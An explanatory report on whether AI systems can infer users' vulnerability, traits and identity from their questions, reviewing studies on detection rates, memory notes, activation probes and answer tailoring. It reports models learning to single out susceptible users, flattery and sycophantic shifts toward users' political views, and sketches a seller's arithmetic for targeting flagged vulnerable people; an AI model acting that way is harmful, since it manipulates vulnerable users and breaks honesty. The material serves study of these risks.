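In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) obtained private Instagram messages from 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Ten open-weight language models read messages from a 30-day period and predicted the participants' answers to eight questionnaires.

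The models did best on things that leave a record. With the more effective method of searching the messages, their predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.38 for how often they communicated about mental health on social media, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. The correlations were close to zero or slightly negative for felt support, belonging, disturbed sleep and comparing oneself with others. The models often predicted that someone who received supportive messages felt supported, even when that person had reported otherwise.

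Some of the poor predictions looked good by another measure. A model that gives everyone a score near the group average will be close to most people's real scores, but its predictions won't help an operator pick out the lonely users.

These models were small enough to run on the researchers' own secure machines, so stronger ones might score higher. But they had both sides of conversations with friends, which an answering system doesn't have. Unlike a question about a boiler, those messages at least show whether anyone offered support.

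### Loneliness on a companion service

People who use a chatbot for company provide much more direct evidence. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories totalling 464,687 messages.

In the survey, 11.8% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among users who donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' models classed as companionship. People's stated reasons for using a chatbot can therefore understate how much they use it for companionship.

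Among people who used the chatbots equally intensively, those who gave companionship as their main purpose scored about half a point lower on well-being, averaged over six survey questions. In the donated histories, users with a larger share of companionship conversations also tended to have lower well-being. More intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being in the survey, so long hours on the service would be a misleading sign of unhappiness, and an operator would learn more from what the conversations were about.

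People with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to use the service mainly for companionship and more willing to tell the chatbots about themselves. The link with companionship was weak. Someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller was only about three percentage points more likely to give it as their main purpose. Still, if isolated people generally disclose more, a system will tend to have more information about them than about people with plenty of friends.

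Among people who mainly wanted companionship, the link with lower well-being was stronger for those who disclosed more. This pattern did not appear reliably when the team identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether companionship use lowers well-being or unhappy people seek out companions. Companionship use would be a sign of low well-being in either case, so the direction hardly matters for detecting vulnerability. The comparison with an answering system is limited because the chatbot service invites people to talk about their feelings and play out relationships, which someone who only wants an answer has less reason to do.

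### Distress that people state openly

Some people say outright that they are in distress. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the user's vulnerability in a sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to the user's safety.

The team compared its classifiers' ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test because there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case except the severe ones. The human raters were also reading transcripts, so they could not confirm how the users really were.

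The rates are lower for specific emergencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detection can fail even when users state their distress openly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

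### What a wrong guess costs

In the earlier example of bereaved questioners, about three in four flags were wrong. If a condition is just as rare, affecting 2% of 10,000 questioners, and a system again detects 80% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else instead of 5%, it would flag 160 people correctly and 980 wrongly, so about six in seven flags would be wrong.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
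|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 people flagged, or 14%, have the condition. In general, if p is the prevalence, d the share of true cases detected and f the share of other people flagged,

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

A detector that matched the depression classifier, with a detection rate of about 49% and a false-alarm rate of about 32%, would be correct for 3% of the people it flagged. OpenAI's figure for the prevalence of explicit signs of suicidal planning is 0.15%. At that prevalence, even the better detector would be correct for only 1.2% of the people it flagged.

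A flag that is wrong six times out of seven could at most give a doctor a reason to examine someone properly. Diagnosing people from it would lead to treatment, worry or a damaging medical record for 980 people who didn't need help, and would miss 40 people who did.

A persuader has different costs. Imagine a seller whose special message earns an average of £10 more from each person with the condition, but loses £1 from each person without it, because some find it odd and leave. If the seller sends the message to everyone, it gains £2,000 and loses £9,800, for a net loss of £7,800. If the seller sends it only to the people flagged, it gains £1,600 and loses £980, for a profit of £620. Using the flags makes the message profitable even though 86% of the people flagged don't have the condition.

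The profit disappears if each wrong guess costs more than about £1.63. If wrong guesses cost nothing, the seller has no reason to work out who is vulnerable, because sending the message to all 10,000 people would earn £2,000, £400 more than sending it only to those flagged. So inferring vulnerability is most useful to a persuader when a wrong guess costs something, but not much.

### From a condition to a message that exploits it

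The £10 in this example assumes that the seller has a message that works on people with the condition, which detecting the condition doesn't provide. A lonely person might respond to a warm answer or be embarrassed by warmth from a machine, and a frightened person might accept the first remedy offered or check every answer twice. The correlations between attachment anxiety and trust don't show which reaction is more likely, because Wang and colleagues did not test any messages. They do suggest that a company could put up a paywall when someone seems to need reassurance, which would take no clever wording, but they offer this only as a possibility.

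There is some evidence that vulnerable people are more affected by what a chatbot tells them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions were more common among users whom a model rated as more vulnerable. In those conversations, more vulnerable users were also more likely to show signs of actual harm, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. But the same model judged both vulnerability and harm from the same transcript, and a user who describes a disaster gives it evidence of both. People in trouble may also have more important decisions to regret.

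An operator could look for an effective message by sending different answers to people it had flagged and comparing what they did next. It would need to see some result, such as a purchase, a rating or a return visit. Training can have a similar effect without anyone planning it, and in some experiments models have learned to single out susceptible users. Training on users' approval would not reliably prevent this. In user feedback on Claude.ai, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

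A question that reveals a gap in someone's knowledge also shows how to exploit it. If a tenant asks whether they have to pay a renewal fee, a dishonest system working for letting agents only has to answer yes. It doesn't need to work out whether the tenant is anxious, lonely or depressed. A tenant who asks only to confirm what a friend has told them will be harder to fool, and anyone can check the answer elsewhere. But many people ask because they can't easily judge the matter themselves, so lack of knowledge is probably the vulnerability that an answering system is best placed to find and exploit.

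### Using the same inference to help

A system that made no inferences about vulnerability would also give worse help. Kempermann and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to ordinary questions about health and money. Another model then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular user whose circumstances it was given. For highly vulnerable users, the average score for the same answers fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe).

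Adding up to five facts about the person's situation to each question did not fully close this gap, whether the team chose facts that users said they would be likely to mention or facts that professionals considered important for safety. The scores came from a model that the team had not formally checked against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

In 2025, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress and direct people to professional help. OpenAI estimates that this reduced the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80% in the areas it measured. The clinicians who judged responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard is uncertain. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update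 for detecting subtle or changing cues that suggest a growing risk. The same kinds of cues would also be useful to a manipulative system.

Detecting that a person is vulnerable helps them only if the system then answers differently. In the histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected, ChatGPT recommended a professional in 16.9% of health-related exchanges with people above the depression threshold and 16.0% of those with people below it. People above the threshold sought support about twice as often, but the difference in how often ChatGPT recommended a professional could easily be chance.

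For someone trying to help, as for the seller, the right response to a 14% chance depends on how serious a mistake would be. A reader who doesn't need a helpline number loses only a few seconds reading it, though people may start to ignore such lines if they appear too often. Involving a friend or relative is more serious. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, a feature that connects users at risk of suicide with someone they trust. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the feature is optional and may be hard for someone already in crisis to set up.

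## How much do further questions add, and what if the writer is not the reader?

People who find an answering system useful come back to it. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had sent an average of about 2,750 messages each. Even if a guess about someone's personality from one conversation is nearly worthless, combining the guesses from a hundred conversations might produce a good one, provided their errors cancel out.

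### Averaging weak signals

Suppose a system scores a person's neuroticism after every conversation and averages the scores. Let r be the correlation of each score with the person's actual level, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the scores from any two conversations. Put every score on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging k of them leaves their covariance with the trait (the amount by which the two vary together) at r, but it shrinks the spread. To get the variance of the average, which is its standard deviation squared, add up k scores with a variance of 1 and k × (k − 1) pairings worth ρ each, then divide by k²:

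variance of the average = (k + k × (k − 1) × ρ) / k² = (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

Dividing r by the square root of this variance gives the correlation between the average and the trait:

rₖ = r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

As k grows, rₖ approaches r / √ρ and never exceeds it.

Peters and colleagues found r = 0.11 for a session of 15 messages to a chatbot that only assisted. If the errors in different sessions are independent, the scores from two sessions are related only through the trait, so the correlation between them, ρ, is r × r, or 0.012. Combining ten sessions would then give a correlation of 0.33 with the trait, and combining a hundred would give 0.74. If ρ is 0.3, the correlation with the trait can't exceed about 0.20, however many sessions are combined.

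| Sessions averaged | ρ = 0.012 (independent errors) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

A system would put about 77 people in 100 on the correct side of average with a correlation of 0.74, and 56 with a correlation of 0.20. All these values of ρ are assumptions, and the best evidence for choosing among them comes from posts and diaries, not questions.

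### Do the errors cancel out?

In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro score the personality traits of 1,214 Italian Facebook users twice, from two separate years of posts. With the two models' scores averaged, scores from one year correlated with scores from the other at 0.44 to 0.60, depending on the trait. The scores correlated with users' own questionnaire answers at only 0.18 to 0.31, even with both years and both models combined.

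If the errors had been independent, the scores from the two years would have correlated at less than 0.2, even after correcting for the questionnaire, which had only two statements per trait. So either people were consistently wrong about themselves, or the models made much the same mistakes about each person in both years. Someone who always writes breezily, for example, may get the same undeserved score for extraversion each year. For openness, where the scores from the two years correlated at 0.60, the formula implies that a second year would improve accuracy by 12%, and an unlimited number of years by only 29%.

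Using a second model wouldn't help much either. The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, far more closely than either set did with the questionnaire. An older method's scores were even steadier, correlating at 0.62 to 0.74 between consecutive six-month periods, according to *Latent Human Traits in the Language of Social Media* (2017).

A year of posts is a much bigger sample than one conversation, though, and the extra random noise in a small sample does cancel out as more text is added. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had six models rate psychological problems from one-minute spoken diaries, which 108 people recorded on about 15 days each. The ratings had a split-half reliability of 0.70, a measure of how well ratings from one half of the material agree with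 those from the other. If the halves were sets of days, the correlation between two single days would be roughly 0.14 to 0.24. If one session gives an accuracy of r = 0.11, adding more sessions could then raise it to at most about 0.22 to 0.3. The diaries described the most significant event of the day, so the figures could differ for ordinary questions.

The formula also treats all sessions as equally informative and equally alike, which they aren't. Haber (2015), in *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, compared personality scores from samples of people's writing with scores from much more text by the same people. Samples from a single stretch of time were less representative than random samples of the same size. Ten questions in one week about the same boiler should therefore add less than ten spread over a year. Scores from samples of 4,000 to 5,000 words were, on average, within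 10 percentile points of the scores from the larger text. That is 120 to 150 questions of the length of the nurse's. Haber measured how much text a score needs to become stable, but a stable score can still be wrong.

Guesses about demographic facts behave similarly. Zaman and Garimella had their model guess repeatedly as it read more of each person's ChatGPT history.

| Share of history read | Country correct | Gender correct | Age group correct |
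|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

Accuracy improved most for country, presumably because a long history is more likely to include a currency or a local expression. For gender, twenty times as much text raised accuracy by three percentage points. The model recognised 46% of the women from a quarter of their history and 50% from all of it. If a model associates technical questions with men, each technical question a woman asks makes it more likely to take her for a man. More text made the results worse for Brazilians. The model named the country correctly for 94% of them from a quarter of their history, but for only 81% from all of it.

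Combining texts can still help, as it clearly did when Lee and colleagues guessed people's political party from their Reddit comments. How much it helps depends on whether the new text contains different evidence or more of the same.

### What a stated fact is worth

Zaman and Garimella had removed messages in which people described themselves outright, and those are where a long history can help most. The difference is easiest to see in bits. If two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, a correlation of r between them provides this much information:

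information in bits = −½ × log₂(1 − r²)

At r = 0.11, one session provides about 0.009 bits about a trait. At r = 0.44, roughly what the probing chatbot achieved, it provides 0.16 bits. When ρ = 0.3, even endless sessions can't raise r above 0.20, which amounts to only 0.03 bits.

Suppose that one adult in 50 is a nurse. Reading "I'm a nurse" once then gives the system log₂(50), or 5.6 bits, which is more than 600 times as much as one session provides about a trait.

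Bits measure how far a fact narrows down the possibilities, not how useful it is. Someone selling a remedy for worry might well prefer 0.16 bits about neuroticism to 5.6 bits about a job. But knowing someone's job helps in guessing their working hours, likely income and the kinds of problem they may have, whereas a slightly better guess at their neuroticism helps very little in guessing anything else.

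People keep revealing personal information as they ask more questions. In the histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, an average of 52% of each person's messages with such information came in the first half and 48% in the second. About 25% of these messages concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 11% location. Only 1.5% concerned age and 0.3% gender. These percentages include messages that repeat a fact, as when a nurse mentions the ward many times.

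### Answers that lead to the next question

An answering system can't ask for a missing fact, but an incomplete answer can prompt the person to supply it. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can raise the rent. If the answer is only "That depends on what kind of tenancy you have", the tenant will probably write back to say which kind they have. If the answer covers each kind, the tenant can find the right paragraph without revealing anything more.

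Suggestions can work the same way. An answer that ends "You may also qualify for help with the rent" invites a question about income. A system could learn to write like this even if nobody planned to collect information. If its operator trained it to maximise return visits, slightly incomplete answers might score better than complete ones.

Karnam and colleagues measured how often people follow such leads. Participants had obtained their ChatGPT histories, which covered December 2022 to January 2026, by using their legal right to a copy of their personal data. They were committed users, each with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The team used GPT-4o to label each exchange and counted a suggestion when ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for information.

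Users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored one in 24.6%. ChatGPT made no suggestion in the other 57.1%. When it made one, users followed it about 43% of the time. The share of conversations in which someone followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Karnam and colleagues think the newer model made suggestions more often and users also became more willing to follow them.

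Personal information appeared in 22% of exchanges and 35% of conversations. The most common types were locations, details about family or friends, and health. It appeared in 51% of conversations about health and in more than half of those about job applications and drafting emails, so people can evidently reveal personal information as often in practical tasks as in intimate ones. In early 2023, between 60% and 70% of participants revealed something personal in a given month, and the share later passed 90%.

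About 60% of the conversations in which people followed a suggestion contained personal information, compared with about 40% of those in which they only ignored suggestions. Two simpler explanations could account for this difference even if suggestions don't draw people out. Longer conversations offer more chances both to follow a suggestion and to mention something personal. The two measures also partly overlap, because someone who answers "Which country are you in?" has followed a suggestion and disclosed a location in the same message. GPT-4o, which labeled the conversations, was right about suggestions 75% of the time and about personal information 79% of the time in a check on 50 conversations.

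ChatGPT can ask direct questions, so these figures probably overstate how often people would respond to hints from a system that only answers. People were also least likely to follow suggestions when they used ChatGPT as an adviser, the role most like an answering system's. They followed a suggestion in 25% of those conversations, compared with 42% when they treated it as a companion.

### Remembering questions or seeing each one afresh

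A system can combine questions only if it can link them to the same person. A system that treats each question separately can judge personality no more accurately than the first row of the table of averages shows, and it loses every stated fact once it has answered. If the nurse asks a month later whether a two-year phone contract is a bad idea, a system without memory has only that question to work from, while one with memory can connect it with a new baby, night work and a landlord who may give the nurse reason to move.

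People who know that a system keeps no memory of them have to repeat any relevant background when they ask something, as in "I'm a nurse on nights with a baby due in June, so which shifts can I refuse?" A single question to such a system may therefore contain more personal information than one to a system that already has the background.

An AI system seldom needs a user's past messages to answer a new one. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 27,218 messages from ten people's relationships with an AI companion, over periods of up to 120 days. In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current exchange, and the earlier message they depended on was typically about 2,000 messages back. An operator could therefore drop most of a user's history with little effect on the answers, at least in conversations like these. An operator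 that keeps everything may be doing so to build a profile.

Even a profile built from a complete record can contain mistakes. When Behnam and colleagues had AI systems reconstruct each person's character from the full history, the systems recovered much of what people had revealed but also added things they had not revealed. When the team labeled old messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models referred to them more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points, including in replies that needed no background.

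Users may not notice the additions. In the small pilot study *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), people rated what chat systems with an ongoing history told them about themselves. They gave high marks to 93% of the answers about which languages they used and 86% about their interests, but only 60% about their names and 50% about where they came from. They also gave high marks to 73% of the answers about their personality, but this is weak evidence that those answers were right, because Matšenas and colleagues' participants were just as happy with personality profiles that disagreed with each other.

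Memory is more clearly useful for noticing change. In the diary study, the models' daily ratings correlated on average at 0.28 with people's own reports of how far that day differed from their usual state. A worried question means more from someone who rarely worries, and only a system that remembers earlier questions can tell that the worry is unusual. However, the diarists had been asked to say how they felt, and most people who ask questions have no reason to do so.

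### When somebody else writes the question

All these calculations assume that one person wrote the questions, but people share accounts and ask on each other's behalf. Suppose two people with unrelated personalities hold ten sessions each on one account, and the system takes them for a single user. The combined profile may describe neither of them, because the correlation between the average score and either person's trait is only r₁₀ / √2. If errors are independent, that is 0.23, compared with 0.44 for twenty sessions from one person.

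Zaman and Garimella saw signs of this in their Indian participants' records. They suggest that other household members' viewing gets mixed into a person's YouTube history, and that searches for help with a relative's schoolwork contributed to wrong guesses about income.

Even a single question may have several sources. The facts in it and the way it is written can then describe different people:

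| Who produces the question | Whom the facts describe | Whom the wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| A committee agrees on a text | The organisation | The last person to edit it, or nobody |
| An assistant writes for a manager | Mostly the manager | The assistant |
| A person has an AI rewrite a question | The person | Mostly the AI |
| An AI agent writes a query as one step in a task | The task, and perhaps the person who set it | The AI |

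These are expectations, not measurements. Suppose a hospital committee asks, "Why has the new rota failed to reduce sick leave?" The system can infer with fair confidence that there is a new rota and that sick leave is still a problem. It can't infer how many members blame the rota, because some may have accepted the wording to end the meeting sooner. A personality score based on this question wouldn't describe any one member, because no single member's personality produced it.

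When an AI passes on a person's questions, it removes more of the style than of the substance. In Salemi and Zamani's test, paraphrasing a question barely reduced what a model could infer from it. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) recovered up to 19 of 32 traits of invented people using only a record of the websites their AI research agents visited over several sessions.

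A group can also share a writing style. Kelsey Piper describes in The Argument how Claude failed to identify one of her friends from messages in a private chat channel, but guessed Piper and another member of the channel. Piper attributes this to friends picking up one another's habits of phrasing. This is an anecdote about one group, some of whose members write a great deal in public, and the model may have favoured Piper's name for other reasons. If she is right, a model that fails to identify a writer can still infer which circle they belong to, and some of the interests and opinions common in it.

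### When somebody else reads the answer

Influence depends on the reader, but the system may have information about the reader only through the writer. In that case, the correlation between its score and the reader's trait is r × c, where r is the score's correlation with the writer's trait and c is the correlation between the writer's trait and the reader's. If c were 0.2 for two friends (an invented value), a score that correlates at 0.44 with the writer's neuroticism would correlate at only 0.09 with the reader's. For a manager and an assistant who share only an employer, c could easily be zero.

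Circumstances carry over much better. Everyone on the hospital committee works at the hospital and has to live with the rota. An answer that appeals to their shared interests could suit most of them, while one tailored to the drafter's dislike of conflict might irritate the other members.

Sometimes the writer describes the reader directly. "Explain this to my father, who is 80 and doesn't trust banks" gives the reader's age, sex, relation to the writer and distrust of banks. The writer has good reason to be accurate, because a better description should get a more suitable answer. A system trying to influence the father would get more useful information from that sentence than from years of his child's own questions.

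## Do today's systems form a picture of the questioner and change their answers to fit?

A system can tailor an answer only if what it has inferred about the person is available when it writes that answer. This information, called the user model, can be in three places. A product may store notes between conversations, such as "User is a nurse and works nights". The current conversation is also a record, since the model takes in all of it before each reply. As the model processes text, it also computes a very large set of numbers, called activations, and some of these may reflect what sort of person seems to be writing. Users can usually read the notes and the conversation, but not the activations.

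### What ChatGPT writes down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied the notes, or "memories", that ChatGPT had saved about its users, using histories that 80 people donated. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 notes about 65 of them. In the conversations that produced notes, it saved roughly one for every eleven messages.

Users had asked ChatGPT to save very few of these notes. Only 84 (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". A search for set phrases misses requests that people word differently, but it would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

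Of the notes, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained the kinds that the law protects most strictly, mainly information about health. At least one note of the strictly protected kind was saved for 35 of the 65 people, although OpenAI says ChatGPT does not save sensitive information unless the user asks. These figures are rough because GPT-4o labelled the notes and agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time.

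About half the notes (52%) described a mental state. Nearly three quarters of those described something the person wanted, and 14% described an emotion. A persuader might well find a list of someone's wishes more useful than a personality score.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the notes are mostly faithful to what users wrote. Their main figure is 84%, the average share of a note's words that appear somewhere in the user's history. This test is lenient because a note can reuse someone's words and still get their meaning wrong. The history also included earlier notes, so a mistake repeated from one note to the next could count as a match. When the team compared each note only with the message that prompted it, the overlap was 47%.

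GPT-4o's judgement of whether each note followed from the history is a better guide. GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the same inference would label someone who asks for the arguments against inheritance tax an opponent of it.

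It is hard to predict what ChatGPT will save. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tried to give new accounts a set of political opinions. ChatGPT saved no notes even when they stated the opinions ten times. When they discussed abortion with it as an invented Democrat, it saved a note after eight messages, then saved the same person's views on gun control and diversity programmes after one sentence on each.

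They then started new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers tended to fit the saved opinions. Those given to the account with Republican views used "economy" and "local" more often, while those given to the account with Democratic views used "democracy" and "global" more often. The test was small, and GPT-4o's wording varies between runs anyway, so the result is better evidence that saved notes can affect unrelated answers than of how much they do.

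Companies also infer things about people from their chats for purposes other than answering. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and adverts they see. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT to identify accounts that probably belong to people under 18. The signals it listed included the age of the account and the times of day when it is active, which a system that sees only the text of a question would not have. Neither use requires the assistant to change its answers, but both give a company a commercial or legal reason to build profiles from chats.

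### Reading a model's internal state

A model may infer things about a user without recording them, and its description of those inferences may be wrong. Researchers therefore train probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input.

To build a probe for age, for example, they run the model on many conversations with users whose ages they know and record the activations at the same point in each. They then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates one age group from the rest. With activations x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, a common kind of probe calculates

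s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here is an invented case with only two activations, 0.8 and 0.3, and weights of 2 and −1 for "over 64". The weighted sum is 1.3, so the probe gives a probability of 0.79 that the user is over 64.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about age, but the model might not use it. To find out, researchers alter the activations and let the model continue. In the invented case, subtracting half of each weight changes the activations to −0.2 and 0.8, and the probability falls to 0.23. If the model now recommends different holidays, the change probably affected something its answers depend on.

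The best-known early work of this kind is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Chen, Wu and colleagues. They used Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model now several generations old. They had no real conversations labelled with users' details, so they used language models to play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Their probes identified the right group in 94 to 98% of the conversations set aside for testing.

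The researchers then altered the activations and asked 30 questions for each characteristic, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Another model, GPT-4, looked at pairs of answers and tried to tell which one they had steered towards which group. It succeeded for 93 to 100% of the questions. Some changes went beyond style. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

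Chen and colleagues put the probes into TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that showed the model's current guesses about the user and let the user change them. In a test with 19 people, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six messages. But all 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and at least 17 were between 18 and 34, so a panel that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

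The participants' experiences are more informative than the accuracy. One man who had not mentioned his gender got suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as a woman. When he asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and then set his status to low, the model cut the trip to eight days.

### Is it a picture of a person or just a trace of their words?

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) challenges the accuracy figures. In it, a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences in users' messages, without a language model, was right 91 to 98% of the time on the same kind of role-played conversations. The probes may therefore have detected little more than vocabulary. High accuracy on such data can't establish that the model has a picture of its user, though it may still have one.

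The steering results are harder to dismiss, but they don't prove that the model normally uses the steered activations to represent the user. If a set of activations represents topics and words common among women, strengthening it would make answers sound more feminine even if the model didn't normally use it to represent the user.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, dealt with the vocabulary problem by training their probes only on introductions, some with personal details, such as "I am a 16-year-old", and some without. They then applied the probes to conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. A probe trained without the word "beer" could not have learned to associate it with men, so if it classified a beer drinker as male, the association had to come from the model.

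All three open models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested made such associations, most clearly for gender and race. For some groups, the stereotype outweighed what users had said about themselves. A user who said he was a man and then asked about clothing design could be classified as a woman. The researchers corrected this by steering the models' activations back towards the identity the user had stated.

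Their conversations came from templates packed with stereotypes, which are less common in real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes in a similar way on explicit statements. The probes' average F1 fell from about 0.98 to about 0.4 when they were tested on natural conversations.

Holmov and colleagues then tried a different method on three newer open models, using about 58,000 texts. Nearly half were real chatbot conversations, and the rest were prompts written to get round safety rules. They had each model answer multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave much the same answers as the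 first.

This method reached an average F1 of around 0.67 on natural conversations. The score measures agreement with the model's own answers about the user, which may be wrong about the real person. It still shows that a small part of the model's internal state contains most of its impression of the user.

Changing the 128 numbers also changed the model's impression of the user. In Llama 3.1, it switched the model's answer about the chosen characteristic, for example from male to female, 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. The method was not very precise, since answers about other characteristics switched 37% of the time. Changing the model's impression of the user's intentions could also change whether it refused a harmful request.

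*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), by Yan, Wu and Le, provides the clearest evidence that ordinary hints about a user can change an answer. They wrote pairs of conversations that were identical except that one contained cultural references, slang or hobbies associated with a particular race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Depending on the model, the hints significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups tested. Hints that the user was Black or a child did so in all five models, and hints that the user was White did so in none.

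Yan and colleagues also measured how far each hint moved the model's activations. For hints that a user was Black, larger shifts in activations tended to accompany larger changes in the recommended films, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. Removing the shift often made the recommendations less stereotyped. It usually worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased the stereotyping.

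All this work used fairly small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial ones. To study those, outsiders have to compare the answers that different people receive.

### Same question, different person

A system can vary its answers from person to person without trying to influence anyone. If it gives the nurse advice about phoning the landlord before a night shift, it has adapted to the nurse's circumstances. Blaming the landlord entirely, because the nurse would like to hear it, would be flattery. Influence is deliberate when a system or its operator chooses the answer to get a particular result from the reader, such as persuading the nurse to buy a new boiler they don't need.

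Users of commercial products receive varied answers to the same prompts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste identical prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts to the underlying models through a programming interface, with no user information. When the prompt asked for five company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers generated without user information but only 35% of the answers to real users. The answers to real users also varied more on all eight other requests for recommendations.

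Some of the variation may come from other differences between a consumer product and the bare model. But when the researchers gave the bare models invented user profiles, the answers varied even more than those real users got, so information about the user can have an effect this large. The researchers did not test whether the recommendations suited the people who received them.

### How six systems treated political users

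*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) directly tested whether systems change their position to match the user's. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems as available in July 2026. He randomly assigned each imaginary user a political identity or none. The user revealed any assigned identity over seven messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer.

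The users ranged in five steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if so, where it fell on a scale from 0 to 10. An answer that set out both sides without choosing one counted as declining to take a position. For abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases.

| System | Abortion answers that declined to take a position | Answers with a position that could be scored | Shift towards the user's view for each step, in points |
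|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 649 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 178 | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 135 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 122 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 65 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0 | – |

GPT answered nearly everyone and shifted its position towards theirs, averaging from 4.8 for users at one end of the range to 8.4 for users at the other. Gemma never took a position. Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and only 3% of its answers to everyone else, so its answers varied between users mainly in whether they took a position. Grok shifted only towards conservatives. Its average position ranged from about 0 to 4, so even strongly liberal users did not get a liberal answer.

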